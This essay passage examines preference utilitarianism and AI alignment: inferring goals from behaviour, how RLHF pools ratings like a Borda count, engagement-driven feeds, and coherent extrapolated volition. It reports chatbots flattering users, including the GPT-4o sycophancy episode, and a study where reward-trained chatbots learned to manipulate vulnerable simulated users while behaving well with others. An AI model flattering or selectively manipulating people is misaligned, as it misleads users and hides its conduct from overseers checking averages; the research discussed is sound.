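Gabriel also doubts that engineers can build the machine first and choose its values later. Reinforcement learning trains a machine to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, which suits ethical theories based on maximising something. It is less clear how this method could train a machine to respect rights. The engineers' choice of method could therefore determine some of the machine's values before anyone has discussed them. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers in practice rely heavily on people's preferences, including those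 inferred from their clicks, although a consensus is emerging that such revealed preferences are not enough.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants

Leo keeps refusing the hospital's drug, and his assistant has to work out why. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of anyone's behaviour into two parts: the person's goals, and a "planner", which is whatever turns those goals into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions. Each of these pairs predicts exactly the same refusals:

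| Leo's goal | How he chooses | How to help him |
|---|---|---|
| To get well | Sensibly, but with a false belief about the drug | Explain the evidence |
| To avoid the drug for its own sake | Perfectly | Keep the drug away from him |
| To take the drug | He always does the opposite of what would serve his goal | Give him the drug |
| None | He would act this way whatever he wanted | Nothing helps or harms him |

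Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that this is always possible. For any behaviour and any goals, we can choose a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the goals. Watching Leo for longer won't help, because the result holds even if the assistant can predict what he would do in every situation. If he would accept the drug after reading the trial results, the second explanation becomes that he wants to avoid the drug until he has read them.

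Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and find that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. One of the simplest explanations is that Leo wants to do exactly what he does and never fails, since this requires little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to describe how strong each of his biases is, and biases are complicated. In one experiment they mention, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine.

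The case of opposite goals is more alarming. If we reverse both the goals and the planner in a sensible explanation, we get one that is almost exactly as simple, in which Leo wants the opposite of everything we thought and fails every time. (Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any reasonable programming language. Their claim that sensible explanations are more complicated than silly ones is a conjecture, though they give good reasons for it.)

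Leo's mother plainly knows what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions people share about what others are likely to want and what sorts of mistakes they make. They call these "normative assumptions", and a programmer has to put them in because no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. Asking Leo helps only if we also assume, reasonably, that people usually tell the truth about their aims. Leo may have a definite preference that his behaviour doesn't reveal, unlike Joe in the cafeteria, who may have no settled preference to discover.

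Machine learning researchers usually assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they tend to pick the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference is bigger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic, not just random. For example, if Jack wants to quit smoking but smokes twenty cigarettes a day, a machine that allowed only for random mistakes would infer that he very much wants to smoke.

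### How ratings become a score

Developers of chatbots rely on this assumption when they train on human ratings. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the process, a language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This produces a generator of more documents, not yet an assistant. Most developers then turn it into an assistant mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

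1. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developers train a second model to give every response a score, so that the scores predict people's picks.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that its responses get higher scores.

If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the scores of two responses, the second step assumes that:

Probability of picking A over B = *e*^*u*(A) / (*e*^*u*(A) + *e*^*u*(B))

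When the scores are equal, people pick A half the time. If they pick A three-quarters of the time, A's score must be about 1.1 higher, and if they pick it nine times in ten, about 2.2 higher. The gap depends on how often people pick A, not on how much they care. If nine raters out of ten prefer A, the gap is the same whether they prefer it slightly or think B would ruin somebody's life. Harsanyi measured strength of preference by asking what risks a person would take, but these comparisons include no measure of strength.

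It also matters whose preferences are used to train an assistant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that the raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, who don't represent the world's population. Raters for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, had to consider whether each response was helpful, honest and harmless, but the training combined their judgments into a single score. A rater's choice between responses doesn't show her reasons, such as whether she was going by her own taste or by what she thought was good for the public.

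A preference utilitarian should find this odd. If Leo asks about his illness, the rater who compares two possible answers may be a healthy student in another country. Her preference is about an answer for somebody else, so it is largely an external preference. It may still be good evidence of what would help Leo, if she understands his question and has time to check the facts. But then we are using her as a judge of what is good for him, so we should choose raters for their judgment rather than for being typical members of the public.

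### Pooling the raters

Raters disagree, but the scoring model gives each response only one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the usual training method ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any scores, and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

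Suppose five raters compare three answers, A, B and C. Three rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that training on ratings inherits from Borda's rule. A utilitarian can accept this result, since everyone ranks B first or second and it may well give the most satisfaction overall. But a utilitarian should object to C's effect on the result. If the developers leave C out, A beats B by three votes to two, so they can change which of two answers scores higher by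 changing what else they ask people to compare.

Raters can also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If the three who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to lie, as we would expect from Gibbard's result about collective choice.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for students on low incomes. Suppose that 80% of users are well off, and that reading about the grant lowers each well-off student's utility by 1 unit and raises each poor student's by 20. Mentioning the grant would then raise average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But 80% of the comparisons favour omitting it,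 so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that replacing each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, and then averaging over people, gives the Borda count. So training on ratings does put people on a common scale, whether or not the developers thought about one. Like the rule that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, this method discards the size of her whole range, but it is cruder because it also discards the relative distances between her options.

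The pooling is harmless when people's utilities for every response vary around the average in the same way, as they might when raters differ only through random error. The scores then usually rank the responses in the same order as average utility would. A request to correct some spelling might meet this condition, but a question doesn't if one answer is vital to a few people and slightly annoying to the rest. No method that uses only comparisons can recover the average in every case. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that averaging would always be better, since a rule that responds to intense preferences can also give a few fanatics too much influence.

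They propose giving each response a range of scores instead of one, so that developers can at least see where people disagree. They tested this on a public set of human comparisons, half judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the models which were which. On requests designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary scoring model gave the harmful answer a higher score 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for a model that produced ranges and judged each answer by the low end of its range. The second model was slightly less accurate at picking the more helpful answer to harmless requests, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

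Judging an answer by the low end of its range replaces adding up preferences with something closer to Rawls's rule of looking after the worst-off position, though the worst score here may belong to a safety rule rather than a person. Later researchers have treated the subject as a branch of voting theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can give endlessly many answers and changes as its developers collect more data. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that developers have not yet applied this work to widely available models.

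### What people choose and what they say they want

Social media companies have had longer than chatbot developers to learn from people's behaviour. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, sharing or lingering. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed people both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

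People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small), but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so their behaviour suggested they preferred it, even though they said they wanted its political tweets less.

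The obvious remedy is to go by what people say they want, so the researchers picked, from each person's twenty or so tweets, the ten that the person most wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This part of the study was exploratory, and a larger pool of tweets might have included some polite opponents whom people would have been happy to read. Still, the result suggests that people's stated preferences can include the partisan hostility that Harsanyi wanted to leave out.

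Chatbots raise the same problem with flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the episode, says that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI relied on the users' response. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

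Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence from a controlled experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first checked how common flattery was in 11 models, using 2,000 posts from a web forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer the opposite in 51% of these cases.

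The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people altogether. In one, people read about an invented quarrel and imagined that it was theirs. In the other, they discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, the researchers randomly assigned people to get either flattering answers or more critical ones.

| Effect of flattering answers | Invented quarrel | Real quarrel |
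|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | Up 62% | Up 25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | Down 28% | Down 10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | Up 9% | Up 9% |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know how many apologies the flattery prevented. But a developer who trained a chatbot on these quality ratings would train it to flatter. The flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel, who might have liked an apology and never gets to rate the answer. A preference utilitarian has to count that person's preferences too.

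Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people in general want from an AI. They analysed survey answers in which 1,500 English-speaking people in 75 countries described, in their own words, how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, followed by friendliness and helpfulness with 23%. Some of those who asked for truthfulness wanted the consensus of experts, while others wanted unpopular views that experts might reject.

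The researchers also checked the facts in a random sample of 50 conversations between survey participants and chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are very few, and the study doesn't show that these users were among those who had asked for truthfulness. The cases are best treated as an illustration of how someone who wants the truth, but can't tell which answer is true, could easily reward a confidently stated mistake.

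Like the deceived wife who dies happy, this person has an unsatisfied preference even though she is pleased with the answer. A thumbs-up records how she feels about it, so training on thumbs-ups goes back towards counting pleasant feelings, which Harsanyi wanted to get away from. The developers could reduce the gap between ratings and satisfied preferences by letting people check the facts before they rate, or by asking them again a month later, though both would cost more than collecting a click.

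### Making people easier to satisfy

We can make someone's preferences match the world by changing either the world or the preferences. Suppose a video service learns from Petra's ratings. She rates cookery videos at 6 and angry political ones at 2, but after three weeks of angry videos, she would rate them at 9. Over ten weeks, her weekly ratings would total 60 for cookery videos and 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69 for angry ones, so a system that maximises that total will show her the angry ones.

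Nobody has to intend this, because a system that tries many policies and keeps the ones that earn the highest ratings will find the policy that changes Petra. Asking her at the end whether she is satisfied won't reveal the problem, since she now likes the videos. Ten weeks of the videos were worth only 20 by the preferences she started with. A system that looked just one week ahead would have stuck to cookery, because cookery was worth 6 and the videos only 2, but it would have missed any benefit that takes time, such as learning to enjoy a difficult kind of music.

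The computer scientist Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter study, has studied this incentive with several colleagues. Their paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of deciding what a machine should aim at when it can affect what people want. Each either encouraged some influence that seems objectionable or made the machine too cautious to be useful. Paul's choice between art school and business school should lead us to expect this result. The machine has to judge by the preferences Paul has at some time, and here it also helps determine which preferences he will have.

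In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. The result shows why a developer who checks only the average conversation might miss such manipulation, though not how often it happens with real users.

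Telling an assistant to leave people's preferences alone could also go wrong, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) show in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their mathematical model, an assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and gradually updates it. Because the user relies on the assistant, his values also move towards the picture. Suppose a man's values were at 0 on some scale and have recently moved to 10, while the assistant's picture is still at 0. If at each step the picture closes a tenth of the gap and his values close a fifth of it, and nothing else affects him, they will meet at about 3.3. The assistant will have moved his values two-thirds of the way back to where they were, even though it was only trying to serve them.

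Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants which adapt more readily carry less of this risk. They studied equations and simulations rather than people, and assumed that a person does best with whatever values suit the surrounding society, which many reformers would deny. Their paper also cites experiments on real influence, including one in which brief conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This example also shows why forbidding all influence would be a mistake. If the AI changed people's minds with accurate evidence, it did for them what Anna can do for Leo by showing him the trial results.

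So we need to distinguish good influence from bad. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want machines to distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They argue that a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to do this, because it mixes a person's values with addictions, fads and impulse purchases. A woman who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations. The various ways of correcting preferences all rely on judgments from outside the ranking, such as what counts as full information.

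Edelman and colleagues propose that machines should also record the reasons behind people's preferences and how their values fit together. Petra, for example, could tell the service that she watches videos to cook better for her friends. That would give the service some reason not to count her new taste for angry videos as an improvement. Edelman and colleagues admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical. People's reasons can also change under influence, so after a few months Petra may be able to give a good argument for why she needs to be angry.

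### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most ambitious proposal for using idealised preferences in a machine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. In fact it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but that his "volition" is for box B. So far this is Ron and his pneumonia again. Yudkowsky then extends the idea to everyone alive and to much larger corrections, for use by a machine far more intelligent than any person. The procedure has roughly four steps:

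1. The machine builds a detailed model of each person, including what she wants and how she thinks.
2. It works out what she would want after certain improvements.
3. It compares the results and looks for wishes that agree, or at least fit together. Wishes that it can't predict with confidence, or that contradict themselves, count for less.
4. It acts only where there is enough agreement, and people's objections can stop it more easily than their support can set it going.

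Yudkowsky describes the improvements by asking what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". With these improvements, Leo would know what the clinic's treatment does, someone halfway through a difficult argument would have time to finish it, and Jack would be the non-smoker he wants to be. Yudkowsky also supposes that we "had grown up farther together", so that people's wishes develop through contact with one another.

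Yudkowsky's machine differs from preference utilitarianism because it doesn't add up gains and losses. Suppose the extrapolated selves of seven people each want a change with strength 2, and those of three others each oppose it with strength 3. A utilitarian would make the change, because the total is 14 − 9 = 5. Yudkowsky's machine probably wouldn't, because three of the ten people strongly oppose it. This protects minorities from changes the majority wants, but it also protects existing arrangements, including bad ones that suit three people in ten.

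Yudkowsky wanted to include all of humanity so that the programmers wouldn't impose their own values and people would have less reason to fight over who controls the machine. These are good reasons to include every living person, but they don't explain why anyone else should be left out. Gabriel asks whether a machine should also take account of animals and people not yet born. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, they count only if living people's extrapolated selves care about them. Perhaps those selves would care a lot, since they would know what a pig feels. But a utilitarian like Singer thinks the pig's suffering matters in its own right, and wouldn't want that to depend on what someone else concludes on reflection. The programmers could include animals from the start, but they would then be imposing a moral view, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

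People's extrapolated wishes may also disagree. Anna and the stranger's mother might still each want her own son to have the money. Growing up together might bring them closer or give them more grievances. One person's extrapolated wishes might even conflict with each other, as Ines's ratings of the convent and the sea did. Yudkowsky called this "spread", and his machine responds to it by doing less. If there is a lot of spread, it may do hardly anything about the questions we most wanted its help with.

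The doubts about ideal advisers apply here too, now to eight billion people, and so does Armstrong and Mindermann's result. To extrapolate Leo's wishes, the machine first has to separate his goals from his mistakes, which it can't do without assumptions from its programmers. If they treat love for one's own child as a bias, the extrapolated mothers will agree, though they probably wouldn't if the programmers had treated it as a goal. The programmers' answer to an ethical dispute would then look like a finding about what humanity wants.

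We can't check the answer by questioning a version of humanity that has thought for a thousand years longer than we have. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the outcome beforehand and veto it. But that person would have to judge it by his present values, so if it shocked him, he couldn't tell whether the machine had made an error or had reached a better judgment than his own. A plantation owner with such a veto in 1750 would surely have used it against the abolition of slavery. But without a veto, nobody could stop a machine whose extrapolation had gone wrong.
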